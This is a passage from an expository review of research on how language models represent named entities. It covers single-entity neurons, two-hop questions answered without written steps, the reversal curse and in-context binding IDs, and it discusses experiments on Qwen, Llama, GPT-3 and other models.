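The older and more common view is that a model spreads each entity over many neurons, and that each neuron helps represent many entities. One reason is the limited number of neurons. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 MLP neurons, and the model's training text covers many more people, places and works than that. Combinations of neurons can represent far more entities, since even 1,000 neurons form 499,500 different pairs. Dedicated neurons are therefore plausible for Obama and Paris but cannot be the general rule, which fits Yona and colleagues' finding that the effects are clearest for popular entities.

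A model can also have a signal for one entity that no single neuron carries. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model internals, lists one in GPT-2 small, automatically labelled "mentions of the name 'Barack Obama'". The signal comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set. A direction mixes many coordinates of the hidden state, so a search that ranks neurons one by one could miss it. The label describes when the signal appears, but doesn't show that the model uses the signal to recall facts.

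A neuron that has a large effect need not contain the facts itself. Yona and colleagues propose that such a neuron gives access to facts spread over other parts of the model. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment, in which MLPs over many early layers add associations to the last token of a name. The Obama neuron in layer 2 could start that process by writing a vector that later layers treat as "Obama", and those layers would then add Hawaii, Michelle and the presidency. Suppressing the neuron would disrupt all of these facts at once, even though they are stored in later layers.

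### Identity or spelling

Neither intervention shows whether such a neuron represents Obama or just the word "Obama". A neuron that detected only the word would pass the suppression test, because the model needs to detect the name to identify the subject of the question. It could also pass the activation test, since its output would affect later layers in the same way as the name does. The two can be distinguished by testing whether the neuron also responds when the text refers to Obama in other words.

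Yona and colleagues repeated their search with altered names, but the main results cover only three entities, each with a different kind of change.

- For Barack Obama they varied the spelling and phrasing, and most variants gave the same top neuron.
- For the FBI they compared the acronym with the full name. Both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2.
- For Paris they used the city's name in several languages and scripts, and neuron 231 in layer 1 came first each time.

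The FBI and Paris results are hard to explain by spelling, since "FBI" and "Investigation" are different final tokens and "Paris" written in another script may share no letters with the English name. The Obama variants are weaker evidence, because a misspelled name still resembles the original. The other model families did much worse. Across the three kinds of change, the top neuron stayed exactly the same in 30% of attempts for OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B, 40% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B.

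The full list of neurons for Qwen2.5-7B also contains evidence against a pure identity code. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word. The neuron shared by Madrid and Atlético passed the suppression test for both the city and the club. But Mexico and New Mexico have separate neurons, so earlier words sometimes make a difference. These cases suggest that some of the neurons respond to a final word and others to a whole name.

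Names shared by several people would provide another test. The list pairs Prince with neuron 15522 in layer 1, which passed the suppression test. But a prompt such as "The origin of Prince" does not specify which Prince is meant. If the neuron represents the musician, it should be active for "Prince Roger Nelson" and inactive for a prince of Denmark. Yona and colleagues do not report results for either case.

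They also don't report a result for any description that omits the name, such as "the 44th US president". In an exploratory test, they tried to change a stored fact by training a vector that makes the model name a different spouse for Obama when added to the hidden state at his name. All ten prompts in that test contain the words "Barack Obama", so it doesn't show whether the change would carry over to a description. For the Prince neuron to respond to "the founder of Paisley Park Records", it would have to become active at "Records" within the first two layers, before the model has had much chance to work out who founded the company. If the neuron didn't become active, the model might still identify Prince in later layers without using it.

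## A description in place of a name

"Who is the sister of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" is a *two-hop question* because a model needs two facts in sequence to answer it. The first hop leads from the label to Prince, and the second from Prince to Tyka Nelson. Prince, whose name does not appear in the question, is the *bridge entity*. If "the founder of Paisley Park Records" puts the model in the same state as "Prince" does, the second hop should be no harder than the same question asked with his name.

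### Internal recall of an unnamed singer

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge entity inside Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts from Wikidata facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula. At the last token of the description, they applied the model's final projection $W$ to the hidden state $x^{\ell}$ and read off the log-probability of the first token of the singer's name:

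$$\mathrm{Recall}^{\ell} = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\big)_{\text{Stevie}}.$$

A high score could just mean that "Stevie" is a likely word in any sentence about singers. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer described Stevie Wonder. They changed either the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher half the time. The table shows how often the original scored higher at each model's best layer.

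| Altered part | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |

Changing the relation is the stricter comparison, because both prompts then name the song. Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment implies that any mention of "Superstition" may bring up Stevie Wonder, regardless of the relation in the prompt. The largest model's 76% suggests that it usually does more than this, but the smallest model's 63% is not far above chance. The smallest model's 71% also comes from its last layer, where the score is the probability of "Stevie" as the next word. A writer might well follow "the singer of 'Superstition'" with his name, so part of that result may be ordinary next-word prediction.

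To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's predictions $p_2$ for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions $p_1$ for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness with the cross-entropy $H$, averaged over both directions:

$$\mathrm{Consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2).$$

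At the best layer, consistency rose for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but showed no sign of using it more.

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The 46% is therefore weak evidence that the model uses its recall of Stevie Wonder on the same prompts where the description increases that recall.

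The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. For prompts such as "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president", naming the correct anthem instead of another one raised recall of the country at least 92% of the time in all three models. In this example, though, the anthem's title ends with the country's name, so the model could copy the name from the prompt.

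### One question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six Llama and Pythia models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters process two-hop questions. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. They used *Patchscopes*, a method that has the model express a hidden state as text. The state is copied into the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after a list of names with short explanations ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). If the state from "Imagine" makes the model continue with "John Lennon", it contains enough information to identify him. They tried inserting the state at every layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation matched.

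The table gives results for Llama-2 13B, which has 40 layers. Each layer number is the average layer at which a sign first appeared. The failures are cases where the model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong.

| Sign | 554 correct answers | 413 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 |
| Information passing from "Imagine" to "is" | 82%, layer 15.5 | 71%, layer 17.0 |
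| Answer readable at "is" | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |

In a typical successful run, "John Lennon" becomes readable at the song's title around layer 8. Information about him reaches the final token around layer 15, and "Yoko Ono" becomes readable there soon afterwards. The MLPs don't start to write vectors whose top-scoring token is the answer until around layer 33.

The bridge entity was readable almost as often in failures as in successes, which suggests that the model often retrieves Lennon but then fails to get from him to Ono. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly summarises the mechanistic research as showing that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has retrieved. But enrichment could make Lennon readable at "Imagine" even if the words "the performer of" had no effect. Yang and colleagues changed the relation, but the Patchscopes test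 has no equivalent comparison, so it is weaker evidence that the model understood the description.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop often starts too late. The early layers add facts about a person to a name, but Lennon's identity reaches the final token only halfway through the model, when the layers that could identify his wife may already have run. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and ran the model from there. This *back-patching* gives the state a second pass through the layers in between.

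Back-patching corrected 32% to 58% of the failures in the Llama models and up to 66% in Pythia 6.9B, depending on the model and the position. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some corrections may have come from disturbing the model in many ways until one worked. Timing only partly explains the failures. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, but in Llama-2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

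The step-by-step account fits longer questions less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama-3 8B. When Llama-3 answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity did at the subject around layer 5.6. A model that worked strictly hop by hop could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, so the order Biran and colleagues reported still holds for a description like "the performer of Imagine".

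### Right answers from words that occur together

Yoko Ono co-produced "Imagine", so texts about the song often mention her. A model could learn to associate the title with her name and correctly answer who the performer's spouse is without identifying the performer. Researchers call this a *shortcut*, and it would fail for a song with no such link to the singer's spouse.

Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it didn't need the mention of a performer. If it gave the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is", it was probably producing the name of a famous spouse. The filter removed between 10% and 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. It could still miss a shortcut that needs all the words together, because "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" might together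 make Ono a likely answer even if no two of them would.

Using facts that have never appeared together in training excludes shortcuts more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts in separate training examples. They could answer questions about each fact and could combine two facts if they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance. They could, however, combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps.

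Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used only real facts in *ImplicitHop* but chose them more carefully. They dropped a question if Wikidata directly linked two entities that should be connected only through the bridge. They also dropped it if a later entity's name appeared inside an earlier entity's name, which would exclude the Artsakh anthem. For each model, they kept only questions whose separate facts the model could recall in the direction the question required. A model may have learned that Prince founded Paisley Park Records and still be unable to name the label's founder. Wikidata does not record every pair of entities that writers mention together, so a few shortcuts could remain.

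### Newer models, with and without written steps

Detkov and colleagues tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The models combined two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time, even though they could recall each fact separately. With four facts, the rate was at most 12%. The weakness also affects newly learned facts. A model may correctly identify the new president and recall whom that person married, but still fail to name the president's spouse.

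The models succeeded much more often when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 misleading chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly. They could evidently follow a description to an entity and then to one of its attributes, so most of their trouble must lie in doing this with facts from memory.

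Even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts, success depends on the task and the model. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 arbitrary labels, the models could name a label exactly two steps from a given one only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three people's birth years and three statements linking them to others born in the same year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

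Closed models have improved at combining facts from memory, though not steadily. At the start of 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. Claude Opus 4 scored 31%, higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. In some of these questions the linking fact is a number, such as the age at which Nikola Tesla died, so the scores only roughly measure how well the models handle descriptions of people. There is less evidence about what happens inside closed models, but Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin as the model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas.

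Written steps make the problem much easier. Once a model has written that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, his name is part of the text and every layer can process it. The second hop becomes an ordinary question about a named person. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports high accuracy with written steps, which fits this explanation, and Biran and colleagues expect such steps to work far better than back-patching. But an answer reached this way does not show that the description and the name produce the same internal state, because the model has replaced the description with the name.

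### Descriptions of everyday objects

Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues looked for signs of a name in the internal state that a description produces. Cárdenas Piepereit compared that state directly with the one the name produces, using 200 everyday objects and three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini). The names of these objects are common nouns, so the results bear on named entities only by analogy. A definition of a teapot gives the meaning of the word "teapot", but "the founder of Paisley Park Records" identifies Prince by something he happened to do.

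Each object had a definition and a paraphrase, and 177 also had an entry from the dictionary WordNet. The prompt gave a description without the object's name and ended with "This object is called". The experiments compared the hidden state at "called" with the state at the end of the name in a sentence that had no description. Cárdenas Piepereit, the only human author, directed AI agents that wrote the definitions, paraphrases and code and ran the experiments.

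In the read-out test, the right name competed with ten others of similar familiarity and length. It scored 1 if its state was the most similar to the description's state, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to 1/11. Chance would give an average of

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.27.$$

With definitions, the best layers scored 0.76 in Qwen, 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.91 in Phi-3. A second read-out, based on Patchscopes, stayed near chance in Qwen and Phi-3 and reached only 0.35 in SmolLM2.

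The causal test copied hidden states from the description into a prompt that did not describe the object, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the name. The description had to outperform three controls: descriptions of other objects, a description of one closely related object, and random vectors. For Qwen, some comparisons also used states from an untrained copy of the model. Cárdenas Piepereit decided in advance that the causal test had to succeed no deeper than three-quarters of the way through the model, and that a read-out had to succeed within two layers of that point. All nine combinations of model and description type met this rule through the similarity score, and none relied on Patchscopes alone.

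However, the causal test in the middle layers copied the states at every token of the description, which is close to pasting in the description itself, so it should beat a description of an unrelated object. Copying only the state at "called" is more informative, since the similarity score uses the same state. Halfway through the models, this raised the log-probability of the name by only 0.06 to 0.15 more than copying an unrelated object's state did, and by no more than copying the closely related object's state did. At three-quarters depth, the advantage over the related object was 0.70 in Qwen (making the name about twice as probable), 0.81 in SmolLM2 and 4.28 in Phi-3 (about 70 times as probable).

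The similarity score for definitions follows much the same course, rising from between 0.36 and 0.42 halfway through the model to between 0.68 and 0.90 at three-quarters depth. The two tests therefore agree best in the later layers, where the state at "called" has also begun to predict the next word. Copying that prediction could raise the probability of the name even if the state contained little else about the object. The similarity score barely changed when Cárdenas Piepereit removed the directions most closely tied to the name from the description's state, so next-word prediction probably does not explain that score.

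Phi-3 failed to produce the names of 39 objects but could pick out their descriptions in a multiple-choice test. Cárdenas Piepereit matched 34 of these with similar objects that the model named correctly. Across the middle layers, the similarity score averaged 0.63 for the unnamed objects and 0.61 for the named ones, so a description can bring the model close to the name's state without leading it to produce the name. In the causal test, however, descriptions of the unnamed objects raised the probability of the right name less than descriptions of the named ones did, which suggests that their states contained weaker information about the name.

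## Learning "A is B" and failing on "B is A"

A language model trained on the sentence "Prince founded Paisley Park Records" may learn to answer "What did Prince found?" but not "Who founded Paisley Park Records?", although a person who remembers the sentence can usually answer both. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

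Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a small new set of short sentences about these people. For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

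The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new questions.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Training might make the right name slightly more likely without making the model produce it, so Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and in 11 of them the right name scored slightly lower. Neither more training data nor switching to Llama helped. The failure concerns facts learned in training, since models could answer in the other order when the prompt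 itself stated the fact.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it for the child of each parent, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

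This second experiment is less conclusive. The sample contains only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it could not fail in that direction. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often GPT-4's training text mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son.

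### Why this is a failure of identity

A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" seems to learn how to continue a text after her name. If the name and the description led to a single representation of her, the model could get from either one to the other. But even if it also learns that Daphne Barrington was born in Oslo, it can't answer where the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born, because the description doesn't lead to her name or to anything stored under it. The two-hop failures described earlier were milder, since those models could recall each fact separately in the direction the question required.

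Not every "A is B" sentence should be reversible. For example, "Prince is a musician" can't be reversed to identify Prince, because many other people are musicians. To avoid this problem, Berglund and colleagues used descriptions that were each intended to fit only one person.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training adjusts a model. When the model reads "Daphne Barrington" and has to predict the film, training may change what the middle MLPs add to her name, so that it includes the film. It would also be useful to add her name to what the model associates with the film, but training only makes changes that improve the current prediction, and this one would not. They note that edits to a model's stored facts similarly work in only one direction.

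### How newer models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that comes later in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

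These gaps are far smaller than those in the 2023 experiments, but they don't show that newer models have learned to reverse a fact. Large training sets often contain a well-known fact in both orders, which Berglund and colleagues had expected to hide the problem. Calderon and colleagues did not control the order in which each fact appeared in the training data. They also counted only facts that a model could complete in the original order, which favours the direct questions.

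In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model could choose correctly by checking each option in the direction it learned. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may pick "Oasis" because it can recall the club from the band's name. Reasoning might help in the same way, if the model lists likely bands and then recalls where each one started.

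### Reversal without spelling

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether transformers are unable to learn reversal. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts with six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". Each entity had its own embedding instead of a spelled-out name. The models saw every fact about one group of entities in both directions, so they could learn the rule. They saw each fact about a second group in only one direction and were tested on the other.

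Wang and Sun scored the models by *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), which rewards a model for placing the right answer near the top of its list:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}.$$

If the right answers to four questions came first, first, second and fourth, the score would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.69. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat generous because Wang and Sun report the best score on the test questions at any point in training. Even so, the models clearly learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction.

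Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers now answered 0.0% of the reverse questions correctly, whatever their depth. The facts and the rule were the same as before, so the difficulty must come from having to read and produce names. Wang and Sun propose two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

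### Read as a subject, predicted as an object

*Inconsistency* means that a model represents an entity differently depending on whether it is reading or predicting the entity's name. In "Prince's sister is Tyka Nelson", the model's early layers build a representation of Prince at the end of his name, while its upper layers form a representation of Tyka as it predicts hers. In "Tyka Nelson's brother is Prince", the roles are reversed. If each person's two representations are unconnected, the model has four separate representations for two people, and learning one sentence does not help it learn the other.

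The models without spelling read each entity through its embedding, and training compared their predictions with the embeddings of all entities, so an entity's two representations were connected from the start. Wang and Sun's evidence is that models improve when the design forces the two together. They did not directly measure how far the two diverge in an ordinary language model.

### When two people share a first name

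*Entanglement* means that learning about one entity also changes the representation of another. It follows from the way an MLP writes to the hidden state. Take the last MLP that helps to build a representation from a name, and ignore everything else that contributes to the hidden state. Let $v_k$ again be the output vector of neuron $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ be that neuron's activations for two people. Their representations are

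$$a = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad b = \sum_k \beta_k v_k.$$

Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the directions in which $a$ and $b$ should move to reduce the model's error. Training cannot move $a$ or $b$ directly, because it can only change the weights, here the vectors $v_k$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes each one by

$$\Delta v_k = \eta\,(\alpha_k g_a + \beta_k g_b).$$

If the activations stay the same, the first person's representation moves by

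$$\Delta a = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \Delta v_k = \eta \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^2\Big) g_a + \eta \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \beta_k\Big) g_b.$$

The first term is the required change. The second is interference from the other person, which grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations.

Take two invented people, Anna Berg and Anna Cole, and a layer with three neurons.

| Neuron responds to | Anna Berg ($\alpha$) | Anna Cole ($\beta$) |
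|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1 | 1 |
| "Berg" | 2 | 0 |
| "Cole" | 0 | 2 |

The sum of squares is 1 + 4 = 5 for each woman, and the overlap is 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.1, that Anna Berg's representation should move in the direction (1, 0), and that Anna Cole's should move in the direction (0, 1). Then

$$\Delta a = 0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.1),$$

$$\Delta b = 0.5\,(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) = (0.1,\ 0.5).$$

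Each woman's representation also moves by a fifth of the change meant for the other. If the training step contained only a sentence about Anna Berg, Anna Cole's representation would still move by (0.1, 0). If their names shared no tokens, the overlap would be zero, and training on a sentence about one woman would not change the other's representation.

The interference grows when more people share a name. With ten Annas in one training step, nine others affect Anna Berg. If their effects all pointed in the same direction, the combined effect would be 0.9, more than the 0.5 from her own sentence. If the effects were at right angles to one another, which is possible with hundreds of dimensions, the combined effect would be 0.3.

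This derivation covers one layer and applies to every fact a model learns, so it doesn't by itself explain why models fail only in reverse. A plausible reason is that training corrects errors only in the direction in which the facts are stated. If interference from Anna Cole damages a fact about Anna Berg, training on the next sentence that states the fact repairs the damage, but no sentence in the training data states it in reverse.

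### Two remedies and what they assume

To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun had the model predict the representation that its own lower layers produce for "Tyka Nelson", instead of the tokens "Tyka" and "Nelson". Their design follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Training moves the prediction closer to that representation and further from those of other entities in the same batch, which pushes the model to represent Tyka the same way as a prediction and as a subject.

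The table gives the MRR of this design. The lower layers turn names into representations, and the upper layers predict one entity from another.

| Lower layers | As many upper layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Even a score of 0.23 is far above chance, since the right answer competes with about 80,000 entities. The decline with depth fits Wang and Sun's claim that entanglement accumulates over layers. When 20 entities shared a name token instead of 10, some of the deeper models scored close to zero, which supports the claim more directly.

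To reduce entanglement, Wang and Sun replaced the last MLP in the lower layers with a *memory layer*, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each name can then have units almost to itself, so the overlap in the equation nearly vanishes. Scores rose considerably. Widening the ordinary layers helped much less, even with about as many effective parameters in the lower part of the model. But adding a memory layer to a standard transformer that still predicted tokens did not improve scores. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the more basic obstacle, at least in these small models.

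Both remedies depend on knowledge that a model trained on ordinary text would not have. The JEPA design requires its builders to know where in the model an entity's representation forms. The memory layer solves the reversal problem by assuming that each name belongs to exactly one entity, without the mention variability and mention ambiguity that make identity hard in real text. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the layer would hinder learning where two names mean the same thing. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" would get separate units, and a fact learned under one name would be harder to reach from the other. The musician and his 1979 album, also called "Prince", would share one set of units.

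### Is the cause simpler?

Several researchers explain the reversal curse without referring to how a model represents entities. Left-to-right training on "Prince founded Paisley Park Records" teaches the model to predict the label from Prince, but not Prince from the label. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attribute part of the problem to this training objective. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse a much simplified model where the weight $\Theta_{ij}$ measures how strongly token $i$ predicts token $j$. Training on $i$ followed by $j$ raises $\Theta_{ij}$ but does not change $\Theta_{ji}$.

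This explanation conflicts with Wang and Sun's less than it appears to. Zhu and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed, so a training step can't change how the model treats an entity in both roles at once. In Wang and Sun's models without spelling, the embeddings could change, and even a one-layer model learned to reverse facts. Both cases used the same one-way objective, so the objective alone can't be enough to cause the failure.

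*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support for the inconsistency account. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no new facts, but they train the model to predict the name "Alice" after reading it. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%. Ma and colleagues explain the gain differently. They prove that the added sentences steer a one-layer transformer towards weights that also encode the reverse. The proof assumes that opposite relations such as "husband" and "wife" already have opposite embeddings, so the model starts with part of the rule.

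Other remedies train the model on the missing direction. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, so that "Prince founded Paisley Park Records" also appears as "Paisley Park Records founded Prince". Another method shows the model a copy of the sentence with "Prince" blanked out, followed by the full sentence. The model then has to predict "Prince" after it has already seen "Paisley Park Records".

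Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested blanking on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. It raised Gemma-3 4B from near zero to 45.0% on reverse questions. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. Both models scored 0% when the entity that the reverse question asks for was never blanked out. They succeeded only after training to predict that entity, so they had evidently not inferred the reverse from the original fact.

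Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the MLP activations from which a model answers a question and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from a step to certain other facts. In Gemma these were unrelated facts, and in BERT they were mostly other facts about the same entity. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. This makes correct answers weaker evidence of a unified representation. But it doesn't show that the models represent Prince as two people, because they measured activations at the point where the model predicts an answer. Those activations should differ between the answers "Prince" and "Paisley Park Records" even if each entity had a single representation.

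### Inferring which city a code stands for

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that models can sometimes infer an identity that no training sentence states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places named by codes, such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place. One sentence might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, and another its direction from Kinshasa. Together, these sentences identify City 50337 as Paris, though none of them mentions Paris by name.

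When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use facts they had learned earlier about the city. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from dishes of neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 overall. So a model can connect facts learned under a new name to facts learned under an old one, which is evidence that not everything a model learns stays tied to the words it was learned with.

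The setup made the task considerably easier, though. The models had a standing instruction that the codes stood for real cities, and Treutlein and colleagues chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos because models are biased towards famous places. When the right answer was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

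The direction of the questions matters more for the reversal curse. "What is City 50337?" gives the model the code, as the training data did when the model had to predict a distance. The model can then recall roughly where the place is and name the famous city there. This resembles asking about Daphne Barrington by name, the direction in which fine-tuned models succeed. Treutlein and colleagues also asked some questions in the other direction, such as which place is in France, but they listed the five codes as options. A model could then check each code in the direction it had learned, as it might check "Oasis" against the Boardwalk club.

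A different task in the same paper is closer to a real reversal. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names, and it could then often work out the input from the output. They suggest that it succeeded because it could already invert functions such as $x + 14$. Subtracting 14 recovers the input for every number, but no such rule can be used to derive Daphne Barrington from "A Journey Through Time".

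## Keeping people and their attributes together within a text

The reversal curse affects facts learned in training but not facts stated in the prompt, so models evidently handle the two differently. A passage might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model has no stored knowledge of these two people, so to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, it has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Researchers call this *binding*.

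### One tag for each person and country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each person and their attribute a shared internal tag, called a *binding ID*. If a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, Alice and France would have one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's tag. The tag contains no information about Bob or Thailand, so any other two people in the same sentences would get the same two tags.

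Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023. They changed the hidden states at a name or a country, kept the passage's other states fixed, and asked the model where each person lives. The table shows what the model should answer if the theory is right. Carla and Peru stand for the first person and country in a second passage.

| Change to the hidden states | Where does Alice live? | Where does Bob live? |
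|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok |
| Replace "France" with "Peru" | Lima | Bangkok |
| Replace "Alice" with "Carla" | No clear answer (Carla lives in Paris) | Bangkok |
| Exchange the positions of the two countries | Paris | Bangkok |
| Exchange the tags of the two countries | Bangkok | Paris |
| Exchange the tags of the two people | Bangkok | Paris |
| Exchange both pairs of tags | Paris | Bangkok |

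The model's answers followed these predictions closely. To exchange the positions, Feng and Steinhardt altered each token's position information used in attention. The answers barely changed, although moving a country to a later position made it slightly more probable as the answer for both people.

To exchange tags without exchanging countries, they assumed that the hidden state at a country is a simple sum:

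$$z = f(c) + b(k),$$

where $f(c)$ represents the country $c$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair. Names follow the same formula with vectors of their own. Averaged over many passages, the difference between the states at the second and first countries leaves only $b(2) - b(1)$. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should exchange their tags.

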